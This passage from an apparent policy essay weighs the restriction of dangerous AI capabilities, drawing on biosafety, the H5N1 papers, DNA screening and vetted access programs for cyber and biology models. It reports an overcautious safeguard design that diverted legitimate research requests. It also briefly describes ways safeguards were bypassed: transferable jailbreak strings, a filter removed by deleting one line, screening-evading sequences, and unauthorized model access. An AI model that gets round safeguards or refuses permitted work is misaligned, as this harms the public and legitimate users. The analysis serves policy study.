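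Real developers don't judge independently, because they hire from the same universities and may run the same safety tests. If all ten relied on a single faulty test, the chance of a wrongful release could be as low as 5 percent, the same as for one developer, but if one made the mistake, all ten would. On the other hand, the model leaves out the profit motive, which may make it easier for a developer to believe that a release is safe and could raise its chance of error well above 5 percent.

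Bostrom and colleagues propose that anyone in this position should become less willing to act alone. The developers could share their evidence before deciding. Each could also demand stronger evidence of safety than it would if it were the only developer, because if all the others have decided against release, they may have evidence it lacks. They could also vote. If release required six of the ten developers' votes, the chance of a wrongful release would drop from 40 percent to about three in a million, provided their errors were independent. Shared errors would make a vote much less reliable.

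A badly designed restriction can create the opposite problem, blocking models that should be released. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse also applies when any member of a group can block something. If ten agencies each had a veto, and each independently had a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a good model dangerous, at least one would block it about 40 percent of the time. So a government that wants to prevent reckless releases should limit how many agencies have a veto.

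Bostrom and colleagues admit that their principle might not have improved history, since dissidents and whistleblowers who acted alone have often been right. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most of the people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. A forum reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, uses this admission to argue against them. Their paper suggests, however, that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so hostile to dissent that a bias toward acting alone did some good.

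Whistleblowing also differs from releasing a dangerous model. Ellsberg revealed what a government was doing, and voters could respond. A developer that publishes a model with expert skill in making pathogens gives that skill to anyone who uses the model, and voters can't do much about it afterward. An employee who reveals that a company is hiding the results of a safety test is much more like Ellsberg, and the case for restricting capabilities doesn't require that employee to keep quiet.

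### Treating AI like weapons material

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a policy for governments based on these concerns. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Schmidt used to run Google. Wang was running Scale AI, which supplies training data, at the time of the proposal. He has since become head of AI at Meta, which argues for spreading powerful AI widely.

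Hendrycks and colleagues propose a strategy with three parts. Rival powers would threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects to deter any bid for dominance. Each would also build up its own chip industry and armed forces. The third part is nonproliferation, which means keeping the most dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and small pariah states. They argue that even enemies have an interest in this. The United States and the Soviet Union spent decades preparing to destroy each other, but neither wanted a terrorist group to get a nuclear weapon.

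Advocates of nonproliferation argue that if a technology helps attackers more than defenders, spreading it makes everyone less safe, even if most users are harmless. They think some AI capabilities, especially expert help with virology, probably fall into this category. Because nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, they conclude that governments should prohibit developers from publishing models with an expert virologist's abilities, but should let vetted researchers use those abilities under supervision.

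Hendrycks and colleagues would restrict dangerous capabilities at three points. Governments would track advanced AI chips, much as they track uranium, and the chips could report their location. Developers would protect their model weights from thieves and spies. Companies that offer hosted access would add safeguards and check who their customers are, as DNA suppliers can screen orders for known pathogens.

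The comparison with uranium works better for chips than for weights. Chips are physical objects that only a few factories can make and buyers can't copy. Inspectors can weigh the uranium in a warehouse and notice if some is missing, but weights are a file, and a thief who copies it leaves the original in place. Preventing the spread of weights therefore depends on stopping the first leak or release, and on rival governments applying similar rules.

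In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, though they are more sympathetic to open source. They say it has done far more good than harm for most software and for AI up to 2023. But they expect that to change for some very capable models, which they say developers should not publish, "at least not initially." They have in mind harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

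Proponents of restriction doubt that the benefits of open-source software carry over to AI. When volunteers find a bug in an ordinary program, they can often write a fix and send it to everyone. A flaw in a large model is harder to understand and fix, and an attacker can remove the safeguards. A user could disable the safety filter on Stable Diffusion, an image model, by deleting one line of code. Publishing one model can also weaken the safeguards on others. Researchers used the weights of two open models to generate strings of characters that made those models produce harmful content on request, and the same strings worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude, whose weights were private.

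Seger and colleagues say "initially" because they think a model that is too dangerous to publish now may become safe to publish later, once society is better protected and safeguards have improved. Until then, they recommend other ways to get some of the benefits, such as releasing a model in stages, giving outside researchers deeper access to it and involving the public in decisions about it. These are weaker than publication in some respects. For example, a researcher who depends on the developer for access can lose it after writing an unwelcome paper. But they allow the developer to loosen restrictions that prove unnecessary or tighten ones that prove too weak.

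### If the danger is real, where are the attacks?

Very few people have ever tried to kill thousands of strangers with a disease. That may be because hardly anyone wants to, in which case giving everyone the skill would change little.

A few groups have wanted to cause mass death. Bostrom points to the Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo and to Al-Qaeda, both of which sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. Aum had money and trained scientists, but its best-known attack, which used nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killed 14 people. Both sides can cite this case, because it shows that an organized group can want mass death, but also that money and some expertise may not be enough to cause it.

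The historical record can't show whether motive or skill is scarcer, because a catastrophe needs both. It is also too short to rule out a worrying level of risk. No terrorist has killed 10,000 people with a disease in the past 50 years, but even if the chance of such an attack had been 2 percent every year, there would have been a 36 percent chance of seeing none in that time. And the record comes from a time when an attacker without training had no expert to ask.

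The rarity of mass murder counts against the most alarming estimates of the danger. If one person in a million were ready to commit it by any available means, the United States alone would have about 340 such people, and many of them could already do terrible damage without special knowledge. Attacks on that scale are much rarer than that figure might suggest. Some of these people are probably too disorganized to carry out a long plan, and a model that answers questions won't necessarily change that. An AI agent that could do most of the planning itself would help them more.

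So the rarity of past attacks is a good reason not to restrict a model merely because it has some knowledge of biology. It is a weaker reason to publish a model that can guide a beginner through the whole process, because that would remove one of the two things that may have kept attacks rare.

### The GPT-2 alarm

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that is tiny and writes badly by the standards of 2026. The company declined to release the full version because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse in bulk. Many researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating, and some accused it of seeking publicity. It released a small version at once and larger ones over the following months. In November it published the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

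People who favor open release often cite this case, and it gives their position some support. The harms OpenAI had predicted did not appear on any notable scale when the model came out. A developer can also benefit from calling its product too powerful to release, since the warning makes the product sound impressive. If companies issue such warnings too often, people may ignore a later one that is justified.

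Outsiders didn't wait for OpenAI, either. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, built his own version of GPT-2 in mid-2019 and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to people about the risks. In August, two graduate students at Brown University published theirs. This is a small example of the unilateralist's curse, except that the release seems to have done no harm, so the students who published may have had better judgment.

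But the false alarm over GPT-2 is weak evidence about dangerous capabilities. OpenAI was worried about misleading text, which people could already write by hand, and nobody thought that GPT-2 could help make a virus. GPT-2 could barely write a coherent story, whereas some newer models can find unknown flaws in software. The warnings about biology have also held up better. Seger and colleagues cite a 2023 report in which Anthropic judged that AI's effect on biological misuse was probably small at the time but could become substantial in two to three years. The safeguards that several developers added in 2025 fit that forecast. They don't prove that the new models would have helped a novice, but the developers were acting on test results, while OpenAI in 2019 was guessing how people might use a text generator.

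The mistake over GPT-2 also did little harm. Researchers waited about nine months for the largest version and could use smaller ones in the meantime. OpenAI looked for evidence of harm, didn't find much, and released the model. A longer restriction on a more useful model would do more harm, especially if it kept a medical tool from patients or a security tool from people under attack. Developers can limit that harm by stating in advance which test results would lead them to withhold a capability and what evidence would persuade them to release it.

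## The comparison with dangerous pathogens

Biologists had to decide what to restrict long before AI developers did. Anyone can read about how influenza evolves or look up the genome of the smallpox virus, but almost nobody is allowed to keep the virus itself. Biologists publish most of what they learn and accept strict limits on a small part of their work. Some people want to treat dangerous AI capabilities the same way, which makes sense only if AI models and pathogens are alike in the relevant ways.

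### What biology keeps closed

Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels, depending on the germs they handle. At level 1, students can grow harmless bacteria on an open bench with little more protection than gloves and a lab coat. At level 4, researchers studying Ebola typically wear sealed suits with their own air supply. These rules control how people work rather than who can do the work, and they mainly prevent accidents.

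American law also requires checks on people who want to work with "select agents", several dozen listed germs and toxins that include the anthrax bacterium. A laboratory has to register with the federal government before it holds one, the FBI vets everyone who will have access, and inspectors visit. Just over 200 organizations have registered. According to Fortune (2026), after the anthrax attacks of 2001 Congress made it easier to prosecute people for possessing dangerous agents, even without explicit proof that they meant to build a weapon.

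Smallpox has the tightest controls. After the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980, laboratories destroyed their samples or gave them up. Only two sites may now hold the live virus, one in Atlanta and one near Novosibirsk in Russia, and the WHO inspects both. Even so, the controls missed some samples. In 2014, American government laboratories reported the discovery of smallpox vials that should have been removed or destroyed 35 years earlier, as Epstein (2025) recounts in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

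A newer control covers DNA made to order, which laboratories often buy from commercial suppliers. In 2002 scientists built poliovirus chemically, showing that such orders could be dangerous. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), suppliers began screening orders voluntarily, using software that private groups developed in the mid-2000s. The software compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, the supplier looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

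Jason Gammack, an executive at one of these suppliers, calls the arrangement "largely an honor system". Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it may win business from competitors that screen. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack therefore asks Congress to regulate the industry, a request companies seldom make.

On November 5, 2026, the White House introduced a partial requirement to screen synthetic DNA orders. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers once the policy is fully in force in October 2027. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify their customers, and keep records for at least eight years.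 The policy also requires benchtop machines that print DNA inside a laboratory to refuse any job that a verified screening program hasn't authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. But a privately funded company can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen orders. Bills in both houses of Congress would regulate suppliers directly.

### The bird flu papers

Deciding what to do is harder when the dangerous thing is a scientific paper. In 2011, the H5N1 strain of bird flu was killing more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. That September, Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam told a conference in Malta that his team had produced a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and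 Policy-Makers* quotes Fouchier calling it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had done similar work. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American medical research agency, had funded both groups. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of experts that advises the American government, reviewed the manuscripts. In December it unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) described the request as non-binding and said the government was working on a secure way to give the details to people who legitimately needed them.

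Leading virologists warned of censorship the next day, as Ingham and Hautefeuille (2011) reported in *Scientists fight back in 'mutant flu' research row*. According to Canadian Poultry's *The U.S. Asks Journals Not to Publish Avian Influenza Studies*, Philip Campbell, the editor of *Nature*, said that flu researchers needed the full details and began discussing how to provide them if the journal withheld them from everyone else. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to pause this kind of research for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

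At a WHO meeting in February, the authors presented unpublished data and clarified their findings. They then revised both papers, and at the end of March the board reversed its position. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further changes.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. The majority thought the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets, so the papers would not help anyone do harm soon. They thought knowing the mutations might help health officials watch for them in birds, and that American secrecy could damage the international cooperation that flu surveillance depends on. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's virus seemed about as lethal as the original and that the paper would help someone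 misuse it. They doubted the benefits would come soon, because the virus might evolve differently in nature. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The board was right in December that open science can make exceptions, and the virologists were right that the people tracking bird flu had a legitimate use for the details. A secure way to share the details might have satisfied both, but in March the board was still calling for one and warning of complicated legal questions. So it had to choose between publishing the details and withholding them. It also had to make that choice very late, when the research was ready for a journal, although the board itself pointed out that dangerous research should be identified near the start.

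Later American rules concentrated on whether to fund an experiment. In February 2013 the health department adopted seven conditions for funding this kind of H5N1 research. One was that the virus to be created could also arise through natural evolution. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle and considers it the most important of the seven. Creating a germ that would almost certainly never exist outside the laboratory adds a danger and teaches people little about the diseases they are likely to face.

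The smallpox vials turned up the following year, when government laboratories also reported shipping live anthrax by mistake and contaminating a mild flu strain with H5N1. One group of scientists called for a halt to creating potential pandemic germs until somebody had measured the risks. A second group, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that such research was safe and essential and that its results were too unpredictable for a reliable calculation. In October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more transmissible. Case-by-case review replaced the pause in December 2017.

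In 2024 the government wrote a broader policy, due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but an executive order President Trump signed that month superseded it (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, 2025). Under the replacement policy, issued in July 2026, the government refuses to fund research that has a substantial risk of making a germ more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as helping it spread or resist treatment, if the result could seriously harm society (United States Government, 2026). An independent panel reviews borderline proposals. Scientists whose work unexpectedly meets these criteria must stop at once and report it within 24 hours, and anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

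Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, reads the policy as a ban on experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's and welcomes it. Infectious disease experts fear that the policy will leave the country less prepared for the next outbreak, according to Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026). The policy binds people who take federal money but only encourages privately funded laboratories to follow similar procedures.

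American policy on this research has therefore tightened, loosened and tightened again in fifteen years. The changes were hard on the scientists involved, but they show that a government can lift a restriction when the evidence or the politics changes, whereas nobody can withdraw the papers once they are published.

### Tiers for data and design tools

In 2012 the board wanted a secure way to share dangerous findings, and one now exists on a small scale. In October 2025, *Science* published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, a study led by researchers at Microsoft. They used AI to rewrite known dangerous proteins so that the genetic sequence looked different but the protein might still work. Thousands of the rewritten sequences got through the screening programs that DNA suppliers use.

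The researchers did this on computers and didn't make the toxins. They worked with the makers of the screening programs to fix the problem, and the updated programs caught far more of the rewritten sequences, though not all. Publishing everything would have given attackers a list of sequences that could get past screening at any supplier with old software. So the researchers published the finding and gave the sensitive data to an outside organization, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, which checks who is asking before it shares anything.

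Some researchers want routine restrictions on biological data that could train dangerous AI models. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, numbered from 0 to 4 and named after the laboratory biosafety levels. A dataset's level would depend on how much it could help a model learn to do something dangerous, such as predict which variants of a pandemic virus would spread more easily. According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), more than 100 researchers have endorsed a framework that would handle such data much as hospitals handle sensitive health records, while leaving most biological data open.

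NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) applies the same idea to AI models made for biology. It would sort them by risk and set out how to check that a user is legitimate. Restrictions of this kind needn't always reduce access. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, notes that American biological data is held in separate collections that don't work together. Researchers might be able to use more of it if the owners had a common way of granting access.

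These plans could slow the response to an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) argues that the proposed levels might have restricted much of the early research on the new coronavirus, including work on how mutations helped it bind to human cells. Laboratories worldwide needed those results quickly. An emergency exemption would help only if it were granted very quickly. The new American policy on risky experiments allows up to 30 days for an expedited review. If cases double every three days, they increase roughly a thousandfold in 30 days.

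### Five tests for an AI capability

Biology's controls vary a good deal in strictness, and the reasons for the differences suggest five tests for an AI capability.

One test is how much harm the capability could do at worst. Labs require sealed suits for work with Ebola but not with harmless bacteria. The test needs a limit, though, because almost anything can cause a catastrophe if someone imagines a long enough chain of events. The American policy of 2026 sets a sensible one by counting outcomes that experts would expect with "non-trivial likelihood" and excluding those that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

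Another test is how many people need the capability for legitimate work. Two laboratories are enough for the world's research on live smallpox virus, but far more scientists need synthetic DNA, so suppliers check orders instead of refusing nearly everyone.

It also matters whether people can get the benefit without having the tool. A child who gets a vaccine benefits from virology without handling a virus. The advisory board had this in mind in 2011 when it wanted the warning about H5N1 published without the instructions.

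Withholding details is also easier to reverse than publishing them. The board could change its mind in March because the journals had not yet published. If they had printed everything in December, a later decision to withhold the details would have been useless.

The last test is how quickly defenders can respond. The six dissenters on the board observed that health agencies were badly equipped to detect a highly transmissible flu before it spread. Even after detection, a new vaccine takes months to make and distribute.

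The amount of harm a capability could cause should be considered before the other tests. If the worst plausible outcome is minor, there is little reason to restrict the capability, however few people need it. If the outcome could be terrible, the other four tests help determine what kind of restriction to use and how strict it should be.

| | Drug-discovery model | Language tutor | Vulnerability finder |
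|---|---|---|---|
| Worst plausible harm | New poisons | Bad lessons | Many hospitals or power companies hacked at once |
| Legitimate users | Many thousands of researchers | Hundreds of millions of learners | Anyone who maintains software |
| Benefit without the tool | Yes, patients only need the medicine | No | Partly, through software updates |
| Reversibility | Good if hosted, none if the weights are public | Same, but it hardly matters | Good if hosted, none if the weights are public |
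| Speed of defense | Slow | Not needed | Days to write a repair, often months to install it everywhere |

The drug-discovery model comes closest to a select agent. In 2021, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, told their drug-discovery software to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within six hours it had proposed 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of them, and doing so would have required ingredients and considerable skill. Still, the tests favor keeping a model like this on the developer's servers and letting chemists apply to use it, since patients can benefit from its discoveries either way.

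That conclusion doesn't apply to every AI model used in medicine. Mark Zuckerberg's letter for Meta mentions Biohub, the research organization that he and Priscilla Chan support, which has released open models of cells and proteins to help scientists design drugs. Many such models may be harmless, so it makes sense to sort them by risk, as NTI proposes, before restricting any. Zuckerberg also expects people with uncommon conditions to become directly involved in finding treatments. If that happens, drug-discovery models will have many more legitimate users, and a slow application process will delay more people. But most of them could use a hosted service and wouldn't need the ability to design poisons.

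Access to the language tutor should be as wide as possible. People have to practice Spanish themselves to learn it, so restricting access would take away the whole benefit and protect no one.

The tests give mixed results for the vulnerability finder. It could cause a great deal of damage, but most victims of a cyberattack can eventually rebuild their systems, whereas deaths in a pandemic are irreversible. An expert who finds a flaw in a popular browser can protect a billion people with one update, but no such expert looks after a small clinic's homemade booking system. Zuckerberg argues that giving people these tools is how the "long tail" of systems becomes secure. So permanently confining the tool to a few laboratories would be a mistake. It would be better to give it to defenders first and to others once the important repairs are in place, provided that defenders use the time well.

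### Where the comparison breaks down

A sample of smallpox virus has one dangerous property and very few uses, so keeping it in two laboratories blocks few legitimate uses. A general AI model has thousands of uses, and the people who depend on the harmless ones greatly outnumber those who want the dangerous ones. The same model can also serve both groups. In his letter, Zuckerberg promises everyone a tutor with "a PhD in every subject". That would include virology, so the app that teaches someone a language could also give expert guidance on pathogens.

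People should therefore apply the five tests to each capability rather than to the model as a whole, though a developer that publishes the weights releases every capability it hasn't managed to remove.

Model weights are also harder to recover after a theft. The smallpox vials found in 2014 had been in the wrong place for decades, but officials could still secure and destroy them. A thief could copy a 405-gigabyte model in under an hour over a one-gigabit connection, then pass on further copies just as quickly. The number of registered holders is therefore a much less reliable guide to who has a model than to who has a pathogen.

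A leaked pathogen is worse in one respect, though, because it can spread from person to person after a single accident, while a stolen model does no damage until someone uses it. That delay may give the authorities time to warn likely targets or strengthen defenses.

The biggest difference for policy is that a biological attack needs materials and laboratory skill as well as information. Zuckerberg would regulate the materials because he expects that to be easier than controlling the spread of knowledge. Biology's existing rules give him some support, since they leave the smallpox genome public but restrict access to the virus. Similarly, the American policy of July 2026 generally allows scientists to design new biological agents on a computer but withholds funding from the dangerous experiments that might follow. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring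 AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will have a group monitor the combination of AI and biology without banning it.

People who disagree about access to AI can agree that DNA screening should be mandatory. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, signed an open letter asking Congress to require it, according to Quartz (2026).

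Controls on materials have gaps too. About 34 percent of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, so an attacker might avoid American rules by ordering from abroad. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) is more hopeful, because foreign suppliers that want American customers may adopt American standards. The Microsoft study found that even a supplier that screens every order could miss a sequence that AI has disguised.

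Governments can control both materials and access to dangerous capabilities. Suppose that screening stops nine out of ten attempts to make a biological weapon, and that restrictions on AI models also stop nine out of ten. If the two work independently, only one attempt in 100 gets past both. The real figure would probably be higher, because an attacker clever enough to get past one is more likely to get past the other. It would still be lower than the one in ten that gets past either alone.

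Zuckerberg's approach also assumes that skill will remain scarce. Scientists could publish a virus's genome fairly safely when few readers knew how to use it. The June letter warned of "a real possibility" that AI would erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of reach. A laboratory trial with novices has tested how much AI helps in practice. If a model can supply the missing skill, as Dario Amodei fears, biologists' tolerance for open publication is a poor guide to whether everyone should have access to that model.

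Hacking requires hardly anything physical that could be controlled. An attacker needs a computer, an internet connection and a target, so there is no supplier of specialized materials who could refuse an order. The remaining options are to limit who can use AI hacking capabilities and to fix vulnerable software before attackers exploit it.

Biology also relies much more than AI does on outsiders to decide who gets access. A scientist who wants to work with anthrax must satisfy the FBI and federal inspectors, even if her university trusts her, whereas OpenAI itself decides which customers can use its strongest hacking model.

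## Graded access for vetted users

Graded access, such as OpenAI's vetting of customers for GPT-6 Cyber, means giving users different capabilities depending on who they are and what checks they have passed. Supporters want nearly everyone to have a strong general model, but they would give dangerous capabilities first to people who will use them for defense. This is meant to create a "defender head start", a period when hospitals and software makers can repair their systems before attackers get similar tools.

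Graded access depends on telling defenders from attackers, which is difficult when both make the same requests.

### From staged release to structured access

OpenAI published GPT-2 gradually in 2019, an approach known as staged release, which graded access by time rather than by user. With GPT-3 in 2020, the company kept the weights private and had people apply to use the model through an API, so it could choose among applicants and cut off any who misused it.

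Toby Shevlane, an AI governance researcher, named this approach "structured access" in a 2022 paper. He argued that developers could let people use a model without giving them a copy of it. The developer has to limit what users can do with the model and stop them from getting around those limits by modifying it or working out how to copy it. Both are easier if the model stays on the developer's servers.

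Limits that apply equally to all users become harder for a host to set as a model gets better at hacking, because loose limits help more attackers and strict ones block more legitimate testers. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5 had scored 27 percent on a test of hacking challenges and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had scored 76 percent a few months later. According to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*, the company planned a program that would let only known groups use its latest models for security work.

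### Fifty organizations or thousands

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company had no plans to release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how it gave access to 11 large organizations, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic gave them up to $100 million in usage credits to search for flaws in their own systems and in open-source programs.

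OpenAI chose a wider group, releasing GPT-5.4-Cyber to thousands of vetted defenders on April 23. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* rates that model below Mythos at finding vulnerabilities. A company can check 50 large customers much more thoroughly than thousands of small ones, but most organizations run some software that no Glasswing partner maintains.

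Anthropic soon moved toward the wider design. In June it added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. However, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicts that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced security tools. Even if that means only 200,000, the roughly 200 partners Anthropic had by then were 0.1% of the total.

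A week later Anthropic released its best model in two versions. The public got Claude Fable 5, while Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas. When a Fable user asked about certain high-risk topics in cybersecurity or biology, the system passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that Anthropic was deliberately conservative and expected the system to divert some legitimate security work as well.

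Within months, the company lifted its restriction on searching for software vulnerabilities. The public version, Fable 5.1, lets anyone do this but still diverts requests to write exploits, the programs that turn a flaw into a working attack. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* estimates that the new safeguards interrupt users of its coding tool about 60 percent less often.

A developer can also give people a model's results without letting them use the model directly. In August, Anthropic began running Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product for business customers. The customer submits its own code and receives a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but cannot ask Mythos for an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can try to steer the model.

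OpenAI divided its own program, Daybreak, into two tiers that month. Daybreak Blue offers general models without the extra screen on cybersecurity requests, for work such as reviewing code and investigating break-ins. Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for hacking, for customers authorized to test systems by attacking them. OpenAI also used staged release within this vetted group. On November 5, it released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers and opened the previous model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, to all Red customers, The Indian Express reported. The remaining Red customers were to get GPT-6 Cyber in the following weeks.

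Google has a similar program called Fairwind, which gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cybersecurity guardrails, according to Shao.

### How a security team gets in

In October, Anthropic replaced its single level of vetted access with three tiers and moved the Glasswing partners into the highest. The table is based on the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
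|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Investigating break-ins, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | Attack tests on power grids, flight systems or bank transfers |
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

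Suppose a small firm that tests other companies' defenses wants Red Team access. One of its administrators applies for the whole firm, giving its legal name, address and registration number and describing its work. The administrator must also show a physical passport or other government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie.

The firm then needs evidence that it does this work professionally, such as a testing accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A firm with neither can still qualify, but it must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two testers with recognized certifications. It also needs public information about its services and a recent client reference or a redacted document from a job. Finally, it has to attest to security measures, including background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network connections.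 OpenAI's rule that GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from approved networks has a similar purpose, since a stolen password is less useful outside those networks.

Approval covers only work on the firm's own systems. To use the model for clients, the firm must get separate approval for each service, and its staff must review whatever the client receives. Every tier prohibits activities such as extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days to look for misuse, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. If Anthropic sees activity that breaks its policies, it can narrow or withdraw the firm's access at any time.

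Monitoring matters because vetting will make mistakes. Suppose 10,000 people apply and ten of them are criminals. If vetting catches 90 percent of the criminals and wrongly rejects 5 percent of everyone else, it will admit one criminal and turn away about 500 honest applicants. Stricter vetting might catch the last criminal but would probably exclude many more honest applicants. A host that monitors use can vet less strictly, because it can still remove a criminal who gets through.

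People can also get around the vetting. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a small group in a private online forum gained unauthorized access to it, according to The Next Web. A host can cut off such users when it finds them, but it can't undo what they have already done.

### Vetted access in biology

Strict safeguards can make a model useless to the specialists who could do the most with it. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, because it diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. Its Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the American government, gives approved scientists access to Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research. Scientists and security teams apply separately, and approval to work on software exploits does not give a firm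 extra help with virology.

OpenAI also vets users in biology. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires an organization to have a research purpose that fits its mission and to use the models only for the work it described, such as developing vaccines or diagnostic tests. The organization must also name someone to watch for insider threats and tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects unauthorized access. Watching for insiders is sensible because the FBI concluded that a scientist at an American army laboratory carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks, and a check on the laboratory alone would not have stopped him. OpenAI has a separate application process for GPT-Rosalind, its most capable models for biology.

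NTI's plan for sorting biological AI tools by risk also accounts for how people access them. Only tools at the lowest of its four risk levels would be fully open to everyone. A developer that hosts a riskier tool could use lighter checks than one that releases the weights, because it can monitor how people use the tool. Google DeepMind already makes a similar distinction with AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures. Anyone can use a hosted version, but only people with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can download the weights.

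### What a fair program would publish

NTI also wants the criteria for access to be transparent, defensible and consistently applied. To meet that standard, a company needs to tell applicants beforehand what evidence counts, what each tier allows and how long a decision should take. Rejected applicants need a reason and a way to appeal to somebody who didn't make the decision. Approved users need to know what could lead to losing their access. The public needs figures on how many applicants succeeded, by country and size of organization, because outsiders can't otherwise tell whether a company applies its criteria consistently.

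The table compares Anthropic's cybersecurity rules with OpenAI's biology terms and *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI's August announcement of Blue and Red. OpenAI may give Daybreak applicants more detail than it published in the announcement.

| | Anthropic, cybersecurity | OpenAI, Daybreak announcement | OpenAI, biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed | Detailed, by tier | Kinds of check, no thresholds | General requirements |
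| Permitted uses | Yes, by tier | Yes, by tier | Yes |
| Time to decide | Yes, for two of three tiers | No | No |
| Grounds for losing access | Policy violations, at Anthropic's discretion | No | Whatever OpenAI deems necessary for safety, security or its business |
| Independent appeal | No, but can reapply after seven days | No | No |
| Approval figures | No | No | No |

Anthropic does best at telling applicants what they need to know beforehand, but it has been less consistent about explaining refusals. An October version of *Cyber Verification Program* listed five factors that might keep an organization out. These included its legal environment, such as the risk that somebody could compel it to hand over access, and whether it mainly served military, intelligence or police customers. A later version gives much more detail about evidence but omits this list. A hospital rejected because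 of its government's laws could reapply every week without learning that better paperwork wouldn't help.

The lack of an appeals process is the more serious gap, because the companies have a commercial interest in whom they approve. Axios reports that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and security firms that get access may be able to build products their competitors can't match. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually be best suited to run large security projects like Glasswing. Such a body could also hear appeals, and companies could publish approval figures before it exists.

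### Defenders who still get refused

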